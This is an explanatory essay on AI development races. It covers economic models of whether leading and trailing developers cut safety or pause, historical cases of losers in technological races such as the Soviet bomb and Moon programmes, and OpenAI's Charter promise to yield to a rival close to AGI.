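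Information and enmity can increase the risk. Suppose two teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that their AI will be safe if they win. Each team's speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the faster team wins. The leader's ability is 0.2 higher than the follower's, and both teams know this. If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the follower loses nothing by dropping its safety level to 0, so it does. To stay ahead, the leader can then choose a safety level of only about 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.4 and stay ahead, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60 per cent.

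In a patent race, a follower that knows it is behind stops spending. In this model of an AI race, it cuts safety instead, because it can keep competing without spending anything and so has no reason to leave. The danger is greatest when the teams are almost level, since the leader then has the smallest lead to give up for safety.

Later work supports the concern that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing the industry among more competitors shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. If the model is right, a developer that fell behind and quit would make the remaining race a little safer, but only if its staff and computers did not move to a competitor.

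Some AI race models offer little insight into followers because their competitors are identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two equal players who learn about safety at the same rate. It suggests letting them invest different amounts in safety research, which would give them different risks of building a misaligned AGI.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do model unequal competitors. A "Frontrunner" and a "Laggard", both states, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing makes a state slower but removes the danger from its own system, whereas a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be:

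- Both pause because the danger is too great for racing to be worthwhile.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other to do so, but would otherwise race.
- The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races to overtake it.

The last of these shows how a lead can make the leader careful without making the follower give up. Suppose the loser gets nothing and the Frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, its equations imply that the Laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the Frontrunner pauses. It will do so unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The Frontrunner will pause whatever the Laggard does if it thinks this ratio is above about 1.4. If both put the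 ratio between these two values, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races.

If the loser instead kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the Laggard would agree to pause at 2.2 rather than 3.6. In this model, a higher second-place value makes the Laggard more willing to stop, the opposite of its effect in the table above, because Roussel and colleagues give the loser its share whether or not it raced.

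Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, the race ends when one state builds superintelligence, but they acknowledge as a limitation that the loser might still try to build its own.

### Races without a finishing line

In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, companies earn profits throughout the race instead of competing for a single prize at the end. A company's profits rise as its technology improves and fall as its rival's does, until a disaster ends all profits.

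*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the earlier of the two, assumes that a company cannot restart once it has stopped, but can go on selling what it has already built. In the model, the risk of disaster comes from advancing the most capable technology, so a follower that only catches up does not add to the risk. If the risk is low compared with the extra profit, a company prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

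They show that if each company can see immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology further, but not without limit. In one example, the companies stop at a technology level of about 1.0 when rivalry has no effect on how they divide the market, and somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 when better technology also wins a larger share. If even a small lead wins much more of the market, one company may stop early and let the other go further. The company that stops gives up first place but keeps its existing business, a decision that resembles the follower's in a patent race.

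This cooperation depends on how quickly companies notice that a rival has stopped. If they take too long, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can also tempt a company to wait for its rival to stop first, knowing it will soon find out.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. In one possible pattern of behaviour, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may slow down or pause to let it, and then the two companies advance together at the speed of safety research.

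Whether such restraint can last depends on the risk racing poses to the companies, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single number, the effective hazard. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain one, and racing all the time is no longer stable. Between these limits, either outcome is possible.

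With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader would earn about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down temporarily than by racing at once, if its rival was going to race regardless. So the leader will not start a slowdown alone, even when the hazard is high enough for both to prefer one. If safety research moved at 90 per cent of top speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a slowdown would be possible at a much lower hazard.

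The follower never quits in this pattern, partly because Fudenberg and Koh leave out the direct cost of development. In their model, catching up costs nothing, adds no danger while the leader is still ahead, and increases the follower's profits. A real developer has to pay for chips, power and staff. If those costs were large enough, a follower that is far behind might give up, as it does in a patent race.

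The models differ on whether companies should know more about each other's progress. In a patent race, good information makes a follower quit sooner. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, it makes teams cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it helps companies slow down, because a company that keeps its new models hidden can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. The results differ largely because of whether companies can respond to a rival that races. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once and can't punish a rival for racing, whereas companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can start racing again. AI developers can also start racing again, which is a good argument for the outside evaluators that Amodei proposes.

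### If the winner can stop everyone else

If the first AGI let its owner shut down every other project, second place would be worth nothing. The follower in the worked example would quit before the race ended, because continuing would be worth −50. But this assumes that the follower would be no worse off after a rival won than it is today.

Suppose a government expected a hostile state's victory to cost it 2,000. Winning would then leave it 3,000 better off than losing, so a 5 per cent chance of winning would be worth 150. Because continuing would cost only 100, the government would stay in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI.

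A losing state might also try to stop the winner. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals by Dan Hendrycks and others in which the United States and China deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Firms in a patent race don't have this option, so the usual models, which let a competitor only continue or quit, are too narrow for states.

The winner might not gain this power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that there may be no single winner if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage or independent discovery prevents anyone from keeping it to themselves. Second and third place would then keep some of their value.

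### If nobody knows where the race ends

A patent office can say who won a patent race, but developers don't agree on what counts as AGI. A company could therefore announce that it had built AGI while its rivals denied it and carried on.

The argument that a follower should quit early is also weaker when the distance to the finish is unclear. It works backwards from a point at which the follower would certainly give up, so the follower has to know roughly how far behind it is and how much work remains. If an unexpected idea could change who is ahead, the follower can reasonably hope to overtake. In the worked example with no second-place value, a follower with a 5 per cent chance of overtaking should quit. But if it thinks its chance is equally likely to be 5 or 25 per cent, the average is 15 per cent, and continuing is worth +50. Developers therefore have more reason to stay in the race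 when they are unsure how far they are from AGI.

### If the winner shows that it can be done

A rival's success could also bring back a competitor that had given up. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of ever building AGI, that having AGI would be worth 200 even in second place, and that trying would cost 100. The expected value of trying is −40, so the company quits. Then a rival succeeds. The company now knows that AGI is possible, and perhaps roughly how to build it, so it raises its estimate of its chance to 80 per cent. If copying the rival's approach also halves the cost, the expected value of trying rises to 110. With only the higher chance it would be 60, and with only the lower cost it would be 10, so either change alone would be enough to bring the company back.

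The patent-race result assumes that a firm cannot return after it has stopped and that second place is worth nothing. But AI developers can return if they still have the necessary staff and computers or can get them.

Two findings give this effect some indirect support, though neither comes from a situation in which somebody has already won. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Kassab and Xie find that players in their experiment invested more in a round if, in the previous round, they had benefited from spillovers, meaning knowledge gained from a rival's research.

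The cost of copying also affects what competitors do before anyone wins. In a general study of innovation and imitation, Billette de Villemeur and co-authors found that a high enough cost of imitation can make firms rush to be first and may leave one with the whole market. If copying AGI were cheap, a trailing developer could stop spending, wait for a rival to succeed, and then start again. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this developer from one that had given up for good.

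## What happened in past technological races after one side won

A rival's success can make a competitor give up, work harder, or return to a race it had left. Economic models allow for all three, depending on what the competitor can still gain. Governments competed in several expensive technological races between the 1940s and the 1970s, and archives and memoirs now show what some of the losers did and why.

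### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union already had its own atomic project and spies inside the American one. But according to *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*, a popular account from Gateway to Russia, Soviet leaders had not understood how destructive the weapon would be, and after Hiroshima they immediately ordered faster work.

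On 20 August Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put the whole atomic project under a new Special Committee, chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The edict contains no total budget and left the committee to decide how much money, labour and material the project needed. It also barred other organisations from interfering or asking for information. The munitions minister gave up his post to run the new atomic directorate. The committee was also to find uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and Beria took charge of foreign intelligence on atomic bombs.

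The Soviet project saved time by copying American designs. In June 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers set out work on two bombs in *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), one modeled on the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico and the other on the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Soviet scientists tested the plutonium design in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Unlike the Americans in 1942, they had known from the start that it could work.

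Building the atomic bomb second was worth almost as much to Stalin as building it first. He wanted to stop the United States from threatening him with a weapon he lacked, and a Soviet bomb would do that even if it came four years after the American one. The United States was the only nuclear power during those years but did not prevent him from catching up. The owner of the first AGI might find it easier to stop its rivals, but it would also have to be willing to stop them.

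Stalin already had scientists working on a bomb, so the Soviet case shows a serious competitor speeding up. It is weaker evidence that a victory would lead countries or companies outside the race to join it.

### The Soviet Moon programme

By contrast, the Soviet Union gave up trying to land cosmonauts on the Moon about five years after losing that race. Siddiqi (2004), a historian of the Soviet space programme, explains that when President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, Soviet leaders did not see how serious he was, but by 1963 they did. Sergei Korolev, the leading rocket designer, pressed Nikita Khrushchev to compete, but Khrushchev lost enthusiasm when he heard that a landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*. The government did not approve the programme until 1964.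 Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* puts even more blame on bureaucratic gridlock and feuds between powerful managers.

The programme depended on the N1, a giant rocket with 30 engines in its first stage. The first two N1s failed in 1969, the second in July, the month Apollo 11 landed. The Soviet government carried on. It added about 600 million roubles to the lunar budget around 1970, before spending began to fall, according to an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists. A third N1 went out of control and broke up in June 1971. In November 1972 a fourth exploded seven seconds before its first stage was due to finish firing.

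*Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history published by NASA, describes how the Soviet goal changed. In 1971 a commission recommended replacing the existing lunar craft with more capable ones. Vasily Mishin, who had succeeded Korolev, thought an improved version could land cosmonauts on the Moon between 1978 and 1980. The American analyst Charles Sheldon guessed in 1972 that the Soviets were waiting to outdo Apollo once the Americans had nothing flying. But after the last Apollo mission in December 1972, Soviet leaders seem to have lost interest in the Moon too.

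At a meeting, probably in December 1973, Yuri Mozzhorin, the head of an influential research institute, argued that repeating the American landing would be an open admission to the world that the Soviet Union was behind. He still wanted to keep the N1 for heavy satellites, but more powerful people overruled him. In May 1974 the government dismissed Mishin. His replacement, Valentin Glushko, had opposed the N1 for more than a decade, and in June he stopped all work on it.

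Mishin later blamed Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of space, and said Ustinov's reason was that "the Americans had beaten us to it". Mishin had lost his job in the affair, so he was not a neutral witness. The NASA history describes several other causes, including four failed launches, doubts about the engines, Glushko's old feud with Korolev, and a defence minister who disliked the rocket.

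The failures alone may not explain why the government cancelled the N1. The next one was due to fly in August 1974 with new engines, and its designers were confident. Leonid Smirnov, who had chaired the military industry commission, admitted in 1991 that even the leadership had generally expected the launch to succeed. One engineer pointed out that success would have immediately required large new investments. If the government cancelled the rocket because it feared that expense, it gave up partly because it no longer wanted the missions the rocket was built for.

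Cancelling the programme also meant writing off the billions of roubles already spent on it, and RussianSpaceWeb reports that adapting the N1's planned cargoes to other rockets would have taken at least eight more years.

### Space stations and a copied shuttle

After the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon, it began building space stations. Six Soviet engineers proposed a small station in late 1969, a few months after Apollo 11. Some of Mishin's deputies came to prefer this to the Moon programme because it was more manageable, and their dispute with him split the design bureau. The first station, Salyut, went up in 1971. Three cosmonauts lived on it for about three weeks in June, and their cheerful television broadcasts made them heroes at home. All three died on the way back when their capsule lost its air. The Soviet Union still kept building stations, which gave it an achievement the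 Americans did not yet have. An AI developer that lost the race to AGI might likewise look for a related contest that it could still win.

The same leaders treated the American Space Shuttle differently. In February 1976, five years before the shuttle first flew, they ordered a reusable spacecraft of their own. Most of their senior designers objected to copying the American design, but Leonid Brezhnev and his advisers insisted on it.

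Efraim Akim, a scientist at the institute that studied NASA's shuttle, explained in 1993 why the Soviet Union built its own. He and his colleagues had calculated that the shuttle could not be as cheap as NASA claimed. They then noticed that a shuttle launched from California could pass over the main Soviet cities on its first orbit and drop a weapon on them in three and a half minutes, compared with about ten for a missile from a submarine. They concluded that the shuttle must be mainly military, and the Soviet Union copied it, Akim said, "without a full understanding of its mission".

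According to the NASA history, stories about this decision have become half legend, so Akim's version may be too neat. Still, at about the same time, Brezhnev refused to pay for Glushko's proposed lunar base, which would have cost 100 billion roubles. Soviet leaders were willing to give up a goal they wanted for prestige, but they hurried to match a rival's machine that they thought might be a weapon, even though their own experts saw no economic sense in it.

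### The nuclear-powered aircraft

No rival had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft when the United States gave up on building one. Heat from a reactor would have replaced burning fuel, so that a bomber could stay in the air almost indefinitely without refuelling. Work began in 1946. In its *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, put the cost at $1,040 million over 15 years, nearly all of it shared between the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission.

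Around the end of 1960, the engineers started two jet engines on the ground and ran them on nuclear power alone, but they had not built a prototype aircraft. A 1959 review had found that they were at least four years from flight with an engine that could "just barely fly".

That year a senior defence official told Congress that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over ordinary ones. The Pentagon also had no general military requirement for them. Yet the Air Force's chief of staff, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman and General Electric, one of the main contractors, all pressed for an early flight. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy agreed, partly because a flight would raise the world's confidence in American science. It suggested that the Atomic Energy Commission might take over the project and demonstrate nuclear flight, after which the military could decide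 whether it needed such an aircraft. A project can therefore continue for some time after losing its purpose if the people who work on it and its political patrons want it to.

President Kennedy ended the US nuclear-powered aircraft programme in a message to Congress on 28 March 1961. He said that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect, and that cancelling would avoid spending at least another $1 billion to reach a first experimental flight. Two days later the Atomic Energy Commission told the main contractors, who had more than 7,000 employees working on the programme, that it was over.

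Missiles had also made the aircraft much less attractive, although they are not among these reasons. The United States was already deploying ballistic missiles on land and in submarines that could reach Soviet targets far faster than any bomber. Kennedy asked for more of them in the same message. Ordinary bombers that refuelled in the air could do much of the remaining work.

Another, simpler explanation is that the programme was badly run. Aviation Week (1963), summarising the auditors' findings, reported that continual reviews and changes of direction had doomed it. The Pentagon once took more than two years to make a decision the Atomic Energy Commission had requested. Both explanations may be right, since officials who were unsure what the aircraft was for would have struggled to give it a steady goal.

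### Project Pluto

Pluto was a related project to build a nuclear ramjet, an engine in which a reactor heats the air rushing through it at high speed. The engine would have powered a low-flying missile that carried nuclear bombs deep into the Soviet Union. A 1958 government briefing film, transcribed in What is Nuclear's *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), lists Pluto among the unmanned programmes.

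Pluto is a clearer example than the aircraft because its engine worked. In May 1964, engineers ran a test version on the ground at full power for about five minutes. The government cancelled the project that July, after spending about $260 million. Ballistic missiles could already destroy the same targets in about half an hour, and nobody had a good way to shoot them down. A ramjet missile would also have spread radiation over any allied country it crossed.

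Pluto and the nuclear aircraft are the closest parallels to the hope that human intelligence amplification (HIA) could remove the need for AGI. They show that a government will drop a technically promising project, even after years of investment, when something else already meets the need. But HIA differs from ballistic missiles in at least three ways.

The missiles already existed in 1964, so the Air Force did not have to wait for a substitute. Strong HIA, by contrast, is probably decades away.

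The missiles could also destroy the military's targets at least as well, and the military did not much care how they were destroyed. Amplified humans, by contrast, could do only some of the things people want AGI for.

Dropping Pluto did not make anybody safer from nuclear war, because the two superpowers kept competing with the missiles that had replaced it. Supporters of HIA hope for a substitute that would remove the danger of AGI as well as the demand for it.

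The underlying research also continued. After cancelling the aircraft, the government set aside about $20 million for the next financial year to study reactors and materials that could withstand great heat, with some of the same staff and equipment. If a substitute made AGI unattractive, AI researchers might similarly keep working on the ideas behind AGI under another name.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

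Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that Germany had practically abandoned its project as early as 1942. The Allies learned this towards the end of 1944, which removed the project's original purpose, but they kept going at the same pace.

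In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat described his departure from Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. Miller (2005) quotes a passage in which Rotblat says that, before joining, he had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He never imagined that they would drop it on anyone, even the Germans.

In March 1944 Rotblat was living with the family of James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, the head of the whole project, often came to dinner, and one evening he remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat could not vouch for the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning, and he was shocked. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, tying down the German army while the Allies prepared to land in France.

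The physicist Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's doubts by talking with him about the nuclear arms race Bohr expected between East and West. It was also becoming clear that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. Rotblat reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could hardly be about to finish. But he says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* that he could not rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed, unhappily. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on the bomb, he asked to leave the project.

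Chadwick took the request to the head of intelligence at Los Alamos and learned that the security service had a thick file on Rotblat, in which agents claimed that he was a spy who had arranged to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had actually been meeting somebody in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission and for reasons unconnected with the project, but this still broke a security rule. Fortunately, the agents had given dates for the conversations they invented, which made them easy to disprove.

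The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train to New York, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat wondered why others who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. From conversations before and long after his departure, he gathered several explanations:

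- The most common was curiosity. Scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought that any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some put off the question for longer, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that speaking out alone would harm their careers.

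He thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. In 2001 he added that the scientists, having gone so far, were eager to see their efforts completed. This is one man's judgement of colleagues he knew but disagreed with, and he wrote it down about 40 years later.

The Manhattan Project's leaders don't seem to have considered stopping when the Germans did. The United States was still at war with Japan, and if Rotblat remembered Groves correctly, Groves already had the Soviet Union in mind as another enemy. Secrecy also kept Rotblat's colleagues from hearing about his protest, so he could not set an example for them.

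Other scientists protested without leaving. In June 1945 a group led by James Franck at the Chicago branch urged the government not to use the bomb on civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

Rotblat moved into medical physics so he could choose how people applied his work. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. In 1985 he was still not sure he would behave differently if a similar war came.

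### Comparing the cases with AGI

The table compares the six projects on four points that might explain why some continued and others stopped. Its entries reflect the funders' views at the time, and some are debatable.

| Project | Was second place worth much? | Could one funder cancel? | Could something else do the job? | Was security at stake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Sped up |
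| Soviet Moon landing | Very little | Yes | Partly, since stations also brought prestige | Hardly | Stopped after about five years |
| Soviet shuttle | Yes | Yes | Other rockets, for most purposes | Leaders thought so | Copied the American design |
| Nuclear aircraft | No rival had one | Yes | Largely | Yes | Stopped |
| Project Pluto | No rival had one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| Manhattan Project after 1944 | The rival had dropped out | Yes | No | Yes | Finished the bomb |

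Security fears kept the Soviet atomic bomb project going, but they did not save the nuclear-powered aircraft or Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered missile, because other weapons could do the same jobs. A project seems hardest to stop when its funder fears a rival and has no substitute. A government that expected AGI to decide wars would be in that position, since raising a generation of cleverer scientists would not protect it from a rival that already had AGI.

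A company may care less about war than a government does, but it could still sell the second AGI, whereas nobody would have paid the Soviet Union for the second Moon landing. The Soviet Moon programme is a better guide to how people would behave if they want the credit for creating the first artificial mind. They would lose their reason to continue once somebody else had created one, though they might take years to accept this and start on something else.

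The cases also bear on the claim that developers stop only if their rivals do. The Soviet Union stopped trying to reach the Moon after the Americans had stopped going there, which fits the claim fairly well. But the Americans finished their atomic bomb even though they knew Germany had given up. A rival's withdrawal removes one reason to race, but a developer with other reasons may carry on.

Each of the six projects was backed by a single government that could end it at any time. Fewer than half a dozen men decided whether the N1 would continue, and no private investor could rescue it. AGI has many funders in several countries. If one lost interest, the researchers it dismissed could take their ideas to another. These cases therefore cannot show how a race ends when nobody can call it off.

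These six projects also can't tell us how often losers quit. Three stopped and three went on. Even if they had been picked at random from all the technological races in history, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that stop would run from about 12 to 88 per cent. The sample is far from random, because the projects are all famous, they all involve the United States or the Soviet Union within about 30 years, and several share the same leaders or laboratories. Companies that quietly dropped a product after a competitor succeeded might be a closer match for some AI developers, but few of them leave records like those of Rotblat and the Soviet engineers.

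## How AI companies and governments respond to a rival in the lead

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer known to have promised in writing to give way to a competitor. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

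OpenAI gave up little when it wrote this stop-and-assist clause, because it was then a nonprofit with no shareholders and promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as once saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". An organisation with that goal would value somebody else's safe AGI about as much as its own. But Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that by the end of November 2026, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion and investors who expected more.

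The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to race in the meantime. It committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI promised to yield only once AGI was close, when it would have the most to give up.

### Whether the promise binds OpenAI

Until 2025 the promise had some legal force. OpenAI ran its business through a company whose operating agreement put the nonprofit's mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, pointed this out to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

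In October 2025 OpenAI turned this business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. The two attorneys general set conditions for not objecting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has weaker wording, requiring the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

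Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But its signatories, who include a former OpenAI employee, noted that the commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The certificate contains the mission but not the commitment.

The attorneys general might still try to enforce it. Disputes under California's agreement go to a San Francisco court, so the state could argue there that OpenAI was ignoring the Charter's principles. It would have to persuade a judge that a rival was "close" to AGI, and the Charter gives an example of "close" but no definition. A rival probably couldn't sue for OpenAI's help, because the only parties to the agreement are OpenAI and the Attorney General. The agreement requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice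 before changing the company's mission, but not before changing the Charter.

OpenAI's response to a rival in the lead would depend largely on whether giving way counts as a safety decision. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, so they would have to ignore shareholders' losses. On other matters, a public benefit corporation's board decides for itself how to weigh the interests involved, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not publicly said which issues it treats as safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays, but it has no stated power to make OpenAI's engineers work for a competitor.

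The directors would also face a conflict of interest. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements. The nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the company at the restructuring, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI stopped competing, most of the money for the nonprofit's charitable work might disappear, so a director could sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off if OpenAI carried on.

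Competition law is another obstacle, because it exists to prevent agreements like one company's promise to stop competing with another. Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver even for coordinating the pace of development, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI might need a waiver to keep its promise to stop competing.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have yielded

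In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI had met the condition in its own charter for giving up the race to AGI and should stop competing. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises the blogger's reasons: Altman's predictions now put AGI about two years away, and OpenAI's best models ranked below those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. The post was partly meant to show how far commercial incentives had pulled OpenAI from its founding ideals.

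It does show that, but the premises don't quite establish that the trigger had been met. Altman predicted when AGI would arrive, whereas the clause concerns the chance that a particular rival will succeed. Suppose OpenAI was certain that somebody would build AGI within two years, and gave Anthropic a 40 per cent chance of being first, Google 30 per cent and itself 30 per cent. OpenAI would then expect to lose, but no single rival would have a better-than-even chance of winning.

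"Success" might instead mean building AGI within two years, whether first or not. Several companies could then have a more than 50 per cent chance of success at the same time, and OpenAI would probably be one of them, since the leading companies are only months apart. The clause would require OpenAI to stop when it was itself likely to succeed. The Charter seems to assume that one project will be well ahead of the rest, which makes its trigger hard to apply in a close race.

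OpenAI also decides whether a rival is the kind of project its Charter describes. Asked about Anthropic's safety practices shortly before the company's stock-market debut, Altman answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). If he doesn't know whether Anthropic is safe, he can't confirm that it is "safety-conscious" in the Charter's sense. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, which could make it harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance.

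Evaluators could not settle whether a rival is "value-aligned". Altman told Politico that his views differ greatly from Amodei's because OpenAI thinks the world should accept some bad events for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на OpenAI* reports that he also rejected leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Someone with these views could regard a cautious rival as safe and still think its values were wrong. A Chinese rival would be even less likely to qualify, since Altman describes the race as between democracies and authoritarians (Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*).

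OpenAI's experience with Microsoft, its main early investor, shows how money can affect the definition of AGI. From 2019 their partnership excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use commercially, so they needed a way to decide when OpenAI had built it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces what followed. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn investors about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The Charter has never had such a panel. In April 2026 the companies made their payments independent of technological progress, which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

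The day before that deal, OpenAI published a new statement of principles that left out the promise to yield. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which was the closest he came to the old promise. That could mean a joint pause, after which OpenAI would resume its own work. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the emphasis had moved from the long-term risks of AGI to AI's present effects on society.

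Altman promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles, but he did not mention the Charter or say whether the new list replaced it. In June OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website in August, with the clause intact.

In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stood by the clause, and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That aim is hard to reconcile with the clause, because if a company stopped competing and helped the leader, fewer companies would have AGI.

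### What companies did when a rival overtook them

Companies have usually responded to a rival's success by working faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had been reluctant to release a chatbot of its own, but in February 2023 it announced a public one, Bard. Bard made a factual mistake in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Google carried on, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind.

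DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, surprised the American developers in January 2025 with R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model and was much cheaper to use. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could run it. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The developers were less discouraged. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward. Meta and Microsoft kept their plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres that year. Amodei argued that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports to China.

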